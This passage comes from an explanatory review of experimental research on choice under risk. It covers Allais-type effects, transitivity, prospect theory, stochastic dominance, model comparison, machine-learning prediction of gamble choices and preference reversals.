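so they should be equal. If the second task is harder, her second answer will be more erratic, but overstatements and understatements can cancel out in the average. With a pairwise choice they can't, since more noise always moves the share towards one half.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects* (2024) applied this method online with 900 participants and found no systematic common ratio preference. Some people's valuations differed in the direction of the effect, and others' differed in the opposite direction. The same participants also made pairwise choices, and noise could produce a common ratio effect even in the choices of people whose valuations showed no such preference.

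This result depends on how noise enters valuations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the errors are in utility rather than in dollars, the averages can differ in either direction for someone who obeys the theory, unless she is risk neutral. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged the problem. They show that in the case researchers usually assume, with concave utility and equal noise in every option, the bias would create the appearance of a common ratio preference, so it can't explain why they failed to find one. A possible explanation comes from Shubatt and Yang, who argue that noise compresses people's valuations when a task is complex, which may hide a real effect.

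Another reason for the disagreement is the choice of gambles. By the majority test, only 10% of the pairs in the 2024 experiment show a common ratio effect, and another 10% show the reverse. Its gambles covered a wide range of payoffs and probabilities, whereas earlier researchers had mostly picked pairs with similar expected values. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated that a person with fairly strong probability weighting would reverse her preference in only about one in ten of 3,645 arbitrary versions of the problem. In the others, one option was too attractive for the change in probabilities to alter her choice.

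### Mapping both effects at once

In a sequel, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied the two effects together. They used sets of three pairs, such as:

- $27 for sure, or a 90% chance of $35
- $27 for sure, or a gamble with a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing
- a 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35

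The first and third pairs test for the common ratio effect, and the second and third for the common consequence effect. The first and second test whether people who prefer the $27 to the gamble in the first pair also prefer it to the gamble in the second. Expected utility theory implies that they must, because the second gamble gives a 10% chance of playing the first and a 90% chance of getting the $27.

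The experiment had 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of two probabilities: the chance of winning the first gamble (90% in the example) and the factor that scales it down (one tenth). For each pair, participants filled in a price list to show how large the higher prize had to be for the options to seem equally good. Later they made pairwise choices between similar gambles.

Both classic effects appeared near the classic problems, where the chance of winning was high and the factor was small. The common ratio effect shrank as the factor rose and disappeared at one half, while the common consequence effect hardly depended on the factor but reversed when the chance of winning was low. On average, people also liked mixtures, wanting some of the gamble but not all of it. The pairwise choices led to the same conclusions, so the pattern doesn't depend on asking for valuations.

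McGranaghan and colleagues also found that earlier experiments often used the same few probabilities. A third of the 143 common ratio designs used Kahneman and Tversky's, and 42% of the common consequence experiments used Allais's. The table shows the percentage of people who showed the classic pattern minus the percentage who showed its reverse.

| Effect | Classic probabilities | Other probabilities |
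|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | +30 | +19 |
| Common consequence | +17 | −3 |

Many people's choices in Allais's problem thus violate expected utility theory, but they are a poor guide to how those people choose in general. The most common combination in the 2026 experiment was a common ratio preference, a reversed common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, and it accounted for only 15% of individual results. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations was noise.

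Repeating each question many times is another way to separate noise from preference. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 Zurich students 18 pairs of gambles, each 11 times, and timed every answer. People usually decide faster when they like one option much better, so response times contain information about the strength of a preference. The researchers infer that a student prefers X to Y if, for every time limit, she chose X within that limit at least as often as Y. They prove that X then has at least as much utility as Y in every model that fits her answers, within a very broad class of models and whatever the shape of the noise.

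The condition identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and these preferences often showed both effects. Because the method analyzes each person's choices separately, differences between people can't explain the result. But the method gives only a minimum for how common the violations are, and it provides no evidence about gambles unlike those the students saw.

### Do preferences go round in circles?

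Expected utility theory also requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that a person who prefers F to G and G to H must prefer F to H. Nearly all alternative theories require this too, so a clear violation would count against more theories than Allais's does. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to produce one with five gambles.

| Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
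|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He drew the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, without printing the number. Neighbouring discs looked almost alike, so he expected people to compare the prizes and choose the gamble higher in the table. The difference in probability between the top and bottom gambles was obvious, so he expected people to choose the bottom one from that pair, which would make their preferences circular.

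Tversky first screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most prone to such circular preferences. Each then saw every pair 20 times over several weeks. Tversky took a student to prefer whichever option she chose more than half the time, and by that standard six of the eight had the predicted circular preferences.

The options a person chooses most often from each pair can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) even if her preferences are never cyclic at any one time. Suppose a student's tastes shift between three rankings, each of which she holds a third of the time.

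| Ranking, best first | F or G? | G or H? | H or F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, G, H | F | G | F |
| G, H, F | G | G | H |
| H, F, G | F | H | H |

She chooses F over G two thirds of the time, G over H two thirds of the time, and H over F two thirds of the time. Yet her preferences are transitive at every moment. Likewise, in an election, majorities can prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

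Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, turned this into a better test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so for someone whose rankings vary but are always transitive,

P(F over G) + P(G over H) + P(H over F) ≤ 2

A circle of five gambles allows a sum of up to 4, so one of Tversky's students could have followed the predicted circle 80% of the time at every step without ever having circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many results that researchers had taken as evidence of circular preferences were consistent with changing but transitive preferences.

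That undermines the evidence for circular preferences but doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive. A person with a circular preference among three gambles who makes mistakes in more than a third of her choices would also pass the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the method based on response times has since revealed violations of transitivity in choices between gambles. Even so, Tversky had picked his gambles and subjects to make circular preferences likely, so his experiment is weak evidence of how often they occur elsewhere.

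### Is a violation a mistake?

Savage himself at first preferred A and D in Allais's problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how he changed his mind after laying out the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. His choice would make no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 was drawn, so he asked only what he wanted if one of the first 11 was drawn. In that case, he preferred the smaller prize for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of the larger one. He therefore switched from D to C, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

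The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), suggests another way to reconcile such choices with expected utility theory. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune. Someone who takes D and draws ticket 1 also gets nothing, but had probably expected to. If the first outcome brings bitter regret, it is a different outcome and can have a lower utility. Suppose that it is −5 instead of 0. Then

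A over B requires 1 > 0.10v + 0.89 − 0.05, so v < 1.6

which is compatible with the v > 1.1 that D requires.

Any choice can be made to fit expected utility theory if its outcomes are described in enough detail, which threatens to make the theory empty. Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. These preferences form a circle, unless staying at home after refusing a climb, which Maurice considers cowardly, is a different outcome from staying at home when no climb was offered. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rule keeps the theory from becoming empty, but it also means that choices alone can't refute the theory as a standard of rationality, because someone has to judge whether Maurice's shame, or the regret over ticket 1,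 is a good enough reason for a preference.

Lara Buchak defends Allais's pattern without redescribing anything. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that it is reasonable to care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, and not just about each ticket separately. In her theory, a person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, and 500 million francs has twice the utility of 100 million, the options are worth

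A: 1
B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ 0.990
C: 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012
D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.020

so she takes A and D. The 1% risk of nothing matters a great deal when it would spoil a certainty, and much less when she will probably get nothing anyway. For Buchak, Savage's argument assumes what it needs to prove, because considering the tickets one group at a time hides exactly these features.

A common objection concerns choices made in stages. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got through could have 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose before the game began. The overall chances of winning are 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, as in the second pair of the common ratio problem, yet 78% chose the 3,000. Suppose someone looks at those overall chances and plans to take the gamble. If she reaches the second stage,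 she wants to switch to the sure 3,000, although nothing unexpected has happened. Defenders of independence regard this as a sign of irrationality. Buchak replies that she can predict her change of mind and plan around it, and that she may lose something by doing so but isn't incoherent.

Researchers have also asked whether people regard their violations as mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the axiom after they had answered Allais's problem, and most stood by their original answers. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found people more willing to revise their choices. They first asked participants which of several rules, including independence and transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants then chose between gambles. When their choices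 broke a rule they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were.

Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them. The results may differ from those of 1974 partly because these participants had already committed themselves to a rule, while Slovic and Tversky's had committed themselves only to their choices. Some may have revised their choices to look consistent after an experimenter pointed out a conflict. But they could also have removed the conflict by dropping the rule, so those who changed their choices instead treated the violation much as Savage had treated his.

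## Which theory best predicts the choices people make?

Choices like those in Allais's problem show that expected utility theory fails for many people, but they don't show which theory should replace it. Prospect theory has been the main candidate since 1979, and researchers usually compare new theories with it first. Tversky and Kahneman revised prospect theory in 1992, and most researchers now use that version.

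### How prospect theory values a gamble

With the median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published, prospect theory values gains and losses from a person's reference point as follows:

gain of x: x^0.88
loss of x: −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 represents loss aversion. A weighting function then turns each probability p into

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p. At 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.13, and a 95% chance has a weight of only about 0.79.

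The 1992 version applies this function to cumulative probabilities. To find the weight of a gain, take the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, and subtract the weight of the chance of winning more. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst one. Consider a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $100, a 40% chance of winning $20 and a 50% chance of losing $10:

weight of $100: w(0.10) ≈ 0.186
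weight of $20: w(0.50) − w(0.10) ≈ 0.234
weight of −$10: w(0.50) ≈ 0.454, using the γ for losses

The gamble's value is therefore

0.186 × 57.5 + 0.234 × 14.0 − 0.454 × 17.1 ≈ 6.2

A sure gain of about $8 has the same value, so the certainty equivalent is $8, although the gamble's expected value is $13.

Now suppose the 10% chance pays $5 instead of $100. The $20 becomes the best payoff, and its weight rises from 0.23 to w(0.40), or about 0.37, although its probability is still 40%. Economists call this rank dependence, because a payoff's weight depends on how it ranks among the others.

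Rank dependence solves a problem with the simpler approach of weighting each probability separately. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) gives the example of a gamble with 99 payoffs just above 1, each with a 1% chance, and a 1% chance of nothing. Separate weighting gives each 1% chance a weight of about 0.055, which makes the gamble worth 6.9, more than six times its best payoff.

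According to Wakker's *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (2025), psychologists had used separate weighting for about 30 years without noticing the flaw. When an economics journal published a version in 1977, the journal received ten comments pointing out the flaw. One came from John Quiggin, then an unknown master's student in Australia, who later devised the cumulative method.

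### The fourfold pattern and loss aversion

The theory is best known for predicting that people's attitude to risk depends on whether they face a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. The table compares this prediction with the median certainty equivalents of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students.

| Gamble | Expected value | Observed | Predicted | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | risk averse |
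| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | risk seeking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | risk seeking |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | risk averse |

This pattern, called the fourfold pattern, could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with a utility function alone. The estimates come from these same students, so the close match is not an independent test. But 22 of the 25 students individually showed the whole pattern, and other researchers have found it too, including in a study of oil executives' choices about large hypothetical sums. Some economists argue that the pattern reflects the difficulty of valuing gambles more than attitudes to risk.

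To measure loss aversion, Tversky and Kahneman looked for how much people had to stand to win before they would accept a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. The median was $61 when the possible loss was $25, $101 when it was $50, and $202 when it was $100, so the median gain required was at least twice the possible loss.

Another comparison shows that the reference point matters. The students compared an even chance of winning $50 or losing $20 with an even chance of winning x or losing $50. To make up for the extra $30 they could lose, x had to be $112, which is $62 more than the $50 prize in the first gamble. When the researchers added $70 to the three fixed payoffs, so that neither gamble could lose money, the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. If people cared only about their total wealth, adding $70 would hardly have changed their answers.

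It is less clear whether people are loss averse about small amounts. Eyal Ert and Ido Erev concluded in 2013 that loss aversion disappears at small stakes. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* replies that such conclusions rely on a 1979 definition that doesn't fit the 1992 version of prospect theory. By that definition, a person is loss averse if she refuses an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. But in the 1992 version, someone who values gains and losses equally could also refuse, because a 50% chance has slightly more weight for losses than for gains. Researchers therefore have to estimate probability weighting before they can tell how much loss aversion remains.

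### A worse gamble that most people choose

One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, whatever the amount, and is higher for at least one amount. The dominated gamble is plainly worse, and the cumulative method ensures that the 1992 theory never predicts a preference for it, whatever parameters the theory is given.

Birnbaum worked out how to make people choose one anyway. Start with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. To make a slightly better gamble, split the 10% in two and raise one half to $14. To make a slightly worse one, split 5% off the 90% and lower it to $90. The result looks like this:

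| Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of $96 | 85% chance of $96 |
| 5% chance of $14 | 5% chance of $90 |
| 5% chance of $12 | 10% chance of $12 |

About 70% of undergraduates chose the worse gamble. It has two attractive payoffs and one poor one, while the better gamble has one attractive payoff and two poor ones.

The mistake is easier to see with 20 numbered tickets, which amounts to splitting both gambles into matching parts:

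| Tickets | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | $96 | $96 |
| 18 | $96 | $90 |
| 19 | $14 | $12 |
| 20 | $12 | $12 |

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, tested both formats online with payoffs in pounds. In the usual format, 68% of people chose the worse gamble, compared with 18% in the split format. Expected utility theory and the 1992 version of prospect theory rule out this difference because both assume coalescing, which means that two chances of the same payoff are equivalent to one combined chance.

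The three researchers disagreed beforehand about whether training would help. In the training, participants switched between the two formats at least six times and watched the parts split and merge. In the first experiment, this lowered the share choosing the worse gamble by only 11 percentage points. In the second, the researchers used repeated questions to separate slips from real preferences, and estimated that 63% of trained participants and 72% of untrained ones truly preferred the worse gamble. Hardly anyone used the option to say they were indifferent. Most people who chose the worse gamble also said it was more likely to give the better outcome, so they seem to have misjudged it rather than knowingly accepted less.

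Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange model predicted the result. In this model, attention to each listed payoff increases with its probability, but less than proportionally, and some attention moves from better payoffs to worse ones. With parameters based roughly on earlier experiments, the 5% chance of $14 gets 28% of the total weight in the better gamble, and the 5% chance of $90 gets 26% in the worse one. The weighted average is about $46 for the better gamble and $63 for the worse one, so the model predicts that people will choose the worse gamble. In the split format, matching payoffs have equal probabilities and therefore equal weights, so the model predicts that people will choose the better gamble.

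Coalescing also matters for Allais's problem. Birnbaum found that when the gambles were in matching split form, violations of independence reversed, became unsystematic or were no longer statistically significant. In the 1992 theory, Allais's pattern comes from rank-dependent weights, which should produce it whether or not the gambles are split.

Wakker replies that when people violate dominance, the violations are of a special kind, and that a theory that allows other kinds is no improvement. This is a strong objection to separate weighting but a weaker one to Birnbaum's model, which computes a weighted average and so can never value a gamble above its best payoff.

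### Does rank matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested rank dependence directly. One of their gambles had a 40% chance of some amount X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They raised the $24 to $29 and asked participants how far the $18 had to fall to make the new gamble exactly as good as the old one. Their answers show how much weight people give to the $24 relative to the $18.

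When X is $21, the $24 is the best payoff and has a weight of w(0.3), or about 0.32. When X is $34, the $24 is in the middle, and its weight drops to w(0.7) − w(0.4), or about 0.16. The $18 is the worst payoff in both cases, so its weight stays the same. The $18 should therefore fall by about $3.40 when X is $21 and about $1.75 when X is $34, given Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates and utility that is close to linear over such small changes.

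Bernheim and Sprenger's own estimates implied drops of 22% to 46% across their gambles, but the observed changes ranged from a 3% drop to a 3% rise. Participants' answers to the same kind of question showed clear probability weighting when the probabilities changed, so they were not simply taking probabilities at face value.

The older prospect theory, without rank dependence, fitted these answers better but failed another test. It implies that splitting one payoff into two almost identical ones makes a gamble more attractive, because two small probabilities together have more weight than one large one. Bernheim and Sprenger found that splitting made people value gambles less. They suggested that people weight each probability separately and dislike gambles with many possible payoffs.

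Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the experiment had captured rules of thumb rather than preferences. Wakker later expanded on this, noting that the changes were only a few dollars. Ramsey had warned in the 1920s that people may not bother about bets that are too small. Participants could also ignore X because it was the same in both gambles, and if they did, its rank could not affect their answers. Wakker points to a 2007 experiment he ran with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used changes of at least €20. Its results mostly supported rank dependence, though weights sometimes changed when ranks had not.

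Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the point about ignoring X. They ran a second experiment in which no payoff was the same in both gambles, and still found no effect of rank. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger reported in 2022 that the result also held under procedures designed to meet several other concerns. In 2024, Wakker accused Bernheim and Sprenger of covering up earlier mistakes. The second experiment makes it unlikely that ignoring X explains the whole result, but it also used small changes, so the objection about trifles still stands.

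Wakker has listed 59 published violations of prospect theory but considers it the best descriptive theory available. This is consistent because a theory can fail a test designed to find its flaws and still predict most choices better than its rivals. To find out whether prospect theory does, researchers have to compare it with its rivals over many choices.

### How to compare theories

Comparing theories by how well they fit people's answers, using the likelihood described earlier, can give prospect theory an unfair advantage over expected utility theory. For gambles with only gains, expected utility theory with a power function is prospect theory with γ fixed at 1, so prospect theory can never fit worse, even if the extra parameter captures only noise.

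One solution is to penalise each extra parameter. Two common measures are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of answers and L the highest likelihood the theory can reach. Lower scores are better. Suppose a person has answered 100 questions. To justify adding γ, prospect theory must make her answers at least 2.7 times as probable under AIC, and at least 10 times as probable under BIC. The two measures can therefore favour different theories on the same data.

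A more direct solution is to estimate the parameters from some choices and use them to predict others. Extra parameters that have only fitted noise will make the predictions worse. The predicted choices can come from the same person, from other people facing the same gambles, or, in the hardest test, from other people facing new gambles.

### The contests of 1994

Two large comparisons appeared in *Econometrica* in 1994, including Hey and Orme's, described earlier. For about 39% of their 80 subjects, no alternative fitted significantly better than expected utility theory or simple expected value. For the rest, at least one alternative did, but which one varied from subject to subject. Hey and Orme suggested that economists should spend more time understanding noise and less time inventing more alternatives.

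David Harless and Colin Camerer combined 23 data sets from earlier experiments. They concluded that the best theory depends on how much simplicity a researcher will give up for a better fit. Their shortlist ranged from expected value, the simplest, to prospect theory and one even more flexible theory. They also found that expected utility theory did much better when both gambles in a pair had the same possible payoffs than when one had a payoff that the other lacked.

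Both comparisons suggest that looking for a single best theory may be a mistake. In *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Harrison and Rutström (2009) assumed that some choices follow expected utility theory and others follow prospect theory. They estimated the share of choices that follow each theory along with the theories' parameters, and their data supported both theories.

### Rules of thumb

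All of these theories assume that people weigh payoffs by probabilities, or at least choose as if they did. In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralf Hertwig proposed that people instead consider one reason at a time. For gambles with gains, their priority heuristic works like this:

1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff, choose the gamble with the better one.
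2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst payoff. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher best payoff.

The heuristic has no parameters to estimate from the data. Its proposers reported that it predicted published choices as well as or better than the established theories, but Birnbaum found that this was true only for selected data and only under certain assumptions about the rival theories.

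He also tested it with two pairs of gambles. In the first pair, one gamble offered a 90% chance of $100 and otherwise $5, and the other offered a 90% chance of $50 and otherwise $20. The second pair was the same except that the 90% chances were 10%. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the gamble with the $20 in both pairs, because the $15 difference between the worst payoffs is enough to decide the choice without considering the probabilities. Most people chose the gamble with the $100 in the first pair and the one with the $20 in the second, so they must have combined the payoffs with the probabilities.

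The researchers who proposed the heuristic replied that people use it only when the options have similar expected values. This condition excludes the first pair, where one gamble's expected value is almost twice the other's. But it doesn't exclude gambles like those in Tversky's study of circular preferences, which have similar expected values. In one experiment with such gambles, the heuristic correctly predicted only 30% of the majority choices, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

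### Prediction competitions

Researchers who test their own theory can choose gambles that suit it, even without meaning to. Ido Erev and colleagues tried to prevent this by holding open competitions. The organisers published people's choices in one set of problems, and entrants submitted models to predict choices in problems they had not seen. In the first competition, reported in 2010, a noisy variant of prospect theory made the best predictions for gambles with stated probabilities.

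The second competition, reported in 2017, covered a much wider range of problems. Erev and colleagues first reproduced 14 well-known anomalies in one experiment, including Allais's. They then added randomly generated problems, some with unknown probabilities and some in which people saw the results of their earlier choices. The organisers also published their own model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), and the most successful entries were variants of it.

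BEAST assumes that people estimate each option's expected value fairly well, then imagine a few possible outcomes and adjust the estimate by the average of those outcomes. They imagine some outcomes according to the stated probabilities. For others, they treat all payoffs as equally likely, look only at the worst payoff, or consider only whether payoffs are gains or losses. BEAST has no weighting function, but a person who sometimes treats a 1% chance of $100 as an even chance will find it attractive, much as prospect theory predicts.

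BEAST succeeded partly because of the competition's design. Prospect theory in its usual form doesn't describe how people learn from results, so including feedback favoured BEAST, which the organisers had built to predict choices with feedback.

### Thirteen thousand problems

Most experiments before 2020 used at most a few hundred pairs of gambles, too few to train a flexible machine-learning model from scratch. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a dataset of people's choices on more than 13,000 pairs. They used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. For example, to test expected utility theory, they let a network learn a utility function of any shape but required it to weight each outcome's utility by its stated probability.

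The versions learned from data predicted choices better than the standard formulas. Allowing probability weighting improved predictions, and the most accurate network could use any information about both gambles. When trained on fewer problems, however, networks restricted by a theory did better. Peterson and colleagues then built a model that was easier to understand and almost as accurate as the unrestricted network. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the features of both gambles determine how much each function counts. The value of a gamble can therefore depend on the alternative, which contradicts a basic assumption of prospect theory.

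Later research combined theories with machine learning. In 2025, Ori Plonsky, Erev and colleagues published BEAST-GB, a model that had won a prediction competition in 2018. Its algorithm uses BEAST's prediction and related features of the gambles to build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. On choices13k, BEAST-GB predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural networks trained on the same data. So theory can improve predictions even when there are thousands of problems to learn from.

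In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a large language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Models without such training have more trouble. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 of them on 20 datasets, including choices13k. On average across all 20, the best model's predictions were about 41% closer to the actual distribution of people's answers than the assumption that every answer is equally popular.

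These models predict choices without explaining them, so other researchers use computers to search for short formulas that people can read. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, combined evolutionary search with formulas suggested by a language model. Their 2,640 participants acted as a supplier choosing which of two customers to target with a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Each option is a gamble on zero, one or two sales, but only half of the participants saw the probabilities of those outcomes.

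Prospect theory predicted choices between these gambles well, even for participants who had not seen the probabilities and were unlikely to have worked them out. The search found simpler formulas for this group, based mainly on how much each promotion raised a customer's chance of buying and what that chance became. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that people reason the way a theory describes. For participants who saw the probabilities, adding a prospect-theory valuation to such a formula explained the choices well.

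### How much is left to predict

People typically change about a quarter of their answers when questions are repeated, so even a model based on each person's exact preferences would correctly predict only about 75% to 85% of single choices. The limit depends on whether the changes are concentrated in a few hard pairs of gambles or spread evenly over all pairs.

Predicting what share of people will choose each option is easier, but accuracy is limited here too. Suppose 60% of a population would choose the safer gamble, and a researcher asks 20 people. The observed share will typically differ from 60% by about 11 percentage points by chance, so even a perfect model will appear to make errors when the sample is this small.

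Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that takes such limits into account. They call it completeness:

completeness = (error of a simple baseline − error of the theory) / (error of the baseline − lowest possible error)

A theory that does no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100%. Prospect theory scored about 95% at predicting the average certainty equivalents of gambles with two payoffs, so a better theory could hardly improve the predictions for gambles like these. There is more room for improvement on the varied problems in choices13k, where BEAST-GB and the best neural networks clearly outperform prospect theory.

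### The choice of gambles

A theory's ranking depends heavily on which gambles a researcher includes. Suppose theories A and B make the same prediction for 90 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of gambles, and that A is right on seven of the other ten and B on three. Over all 100 pairs, A's accuracy is only 4 percentage points higher. In an experiment limited to the ten pairs on which they disagree, A would be right 70% of the time and B 30%. A reader might conclude from the first result that the theories are almost interchangeable, and from the second that B is worthless.

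Pairs chosen to separate two theories are the most efficient way to find out which is wrong, but they are unrepresentative by design. Birnbaum's dominance pair refutes the 1992 theory's prediction that people never prefer a dominated gamble, yet a random sample would rarely include gambles with exactly this structure. Random pairs are more representative, but in many of them one gamble is so much better that nearly every theory predicts the same choice. A theory may therefore score well only because people usually prefer more money.

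Even a large random sample of gambles depends on the procedure that generates it. Wakker notes that separate weighting may predict as well as the cumulative method in student experiments with up to about four payoffs per gamble. Separate weighting fails for gambles with many payoffs, such as his example with 99.

How well a model predicts choices also depends on the participants and procedures. In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on choices13k did not transfer well to laboratory data. When one gamble dominated the other, the online participants' choices were closer to 50–50, which suggested that they were answering more carelessly. A network trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added noise to represent this carelessness. The earlier networks had therefore probably learned some patterns that reflected inattention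 rather than preferences.

Isaiah Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues studied more generally how well models transfer between experiments, using certainty equivalents from many experiments. Machine-learning algorithms beat expected utility theory and prospect theory when they trained and tested the models on the same experiment, but the economic theories did better when they tested the models on a different one. A theory with few parameters is less able to fit the peculiarities of one group of people or one set of gambles. BEAST-GB also predicted well in new experiments, perhaps because many of its inputs come from a theory. Despite the tests it has failed, prospect theory is therefore still a reasonable starting point for predicting choices between unfamiliar gambles when there is little data on them.

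## Do choices and stated prices reveal the same preferences?

Some evidence about these theories comes from choices, as in the choices13k dataset, and some from valuations, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. Combining the two assumes procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent questions reveal the same ranking. Under this assumption, a person who would choose one gamble over another should also put a higher price on it.

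### How to get an honest price

Someone who owns a gamble and expects to haggle has a reason to exaggerate what it is worth to her. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that removes this reason:

1. The experimenter gives her the gamble and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it.
2. The experimenter then draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the gamble and receives the offer.
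4. If the offer is lower, she keeps the gamble and plays it.

Suppose a seller values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40. If she asks for $60 and the offer is $50, she keeps the gamble when she could have had $50. If she asks for $25 and the offer is $30, she has to sell for $10 less than her value. Asking for $40 avoids both mistakes. Her price determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives, so she can't gain by misstating her value.

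This argument considers the possible offers one at a time, which is legitimate if she maximises expected utility. Before the draw, the expected utility of asking for a price s is

the sum of (chance of the offer) × u(offer), over all offers of s or more
\+ (chance of an offer below s) × EU(gamble)

Each offer adds its own term to her expected utility, so she should sell at exactly the offers whose utility is at least that of the gamble. If she violates the independence axiom, the terms don't separate this way, and her best price may differ from her certainty equivalent.

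### Two bets and two rankings

In their 1971 experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets of about equal expected value. One, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the other, the $ bet, offered a lower probability of a large prize. In the experiment with real money, 14 male students chose between the bets in six pairs and later priced each bet by the method above. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final, binding round. The prizes were in points, which the experimenter later converted into as much as $8.

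Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with one student, who gave these prices:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Expected value | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| $ bet | 11/36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

He chose the P bet all three times but priced the $ bet higher each time, which is a preference reversal. Even his price for the P bet was too high, since he could win at most 400 points on it and might lose 100.

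Someone with these preferences could lose money without playing either bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 550 points, swaps it for the P bet, which he likes better, and buys the P bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had made reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trick, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

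The table shows how often each kind of reversal occurred in the three experiments, as a share of all answers.

| Experiment | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 43% | 3% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 27% | 13% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 32% | 5% |

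In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. On average, they asked for $3.56 more than expected value for the $ bets and 7 cents less for the P bets. In the second experiment, students instead stated the most they would pay for a bet. Their prices for the $ bets were slightly below expected value, and there were fewer reversals.

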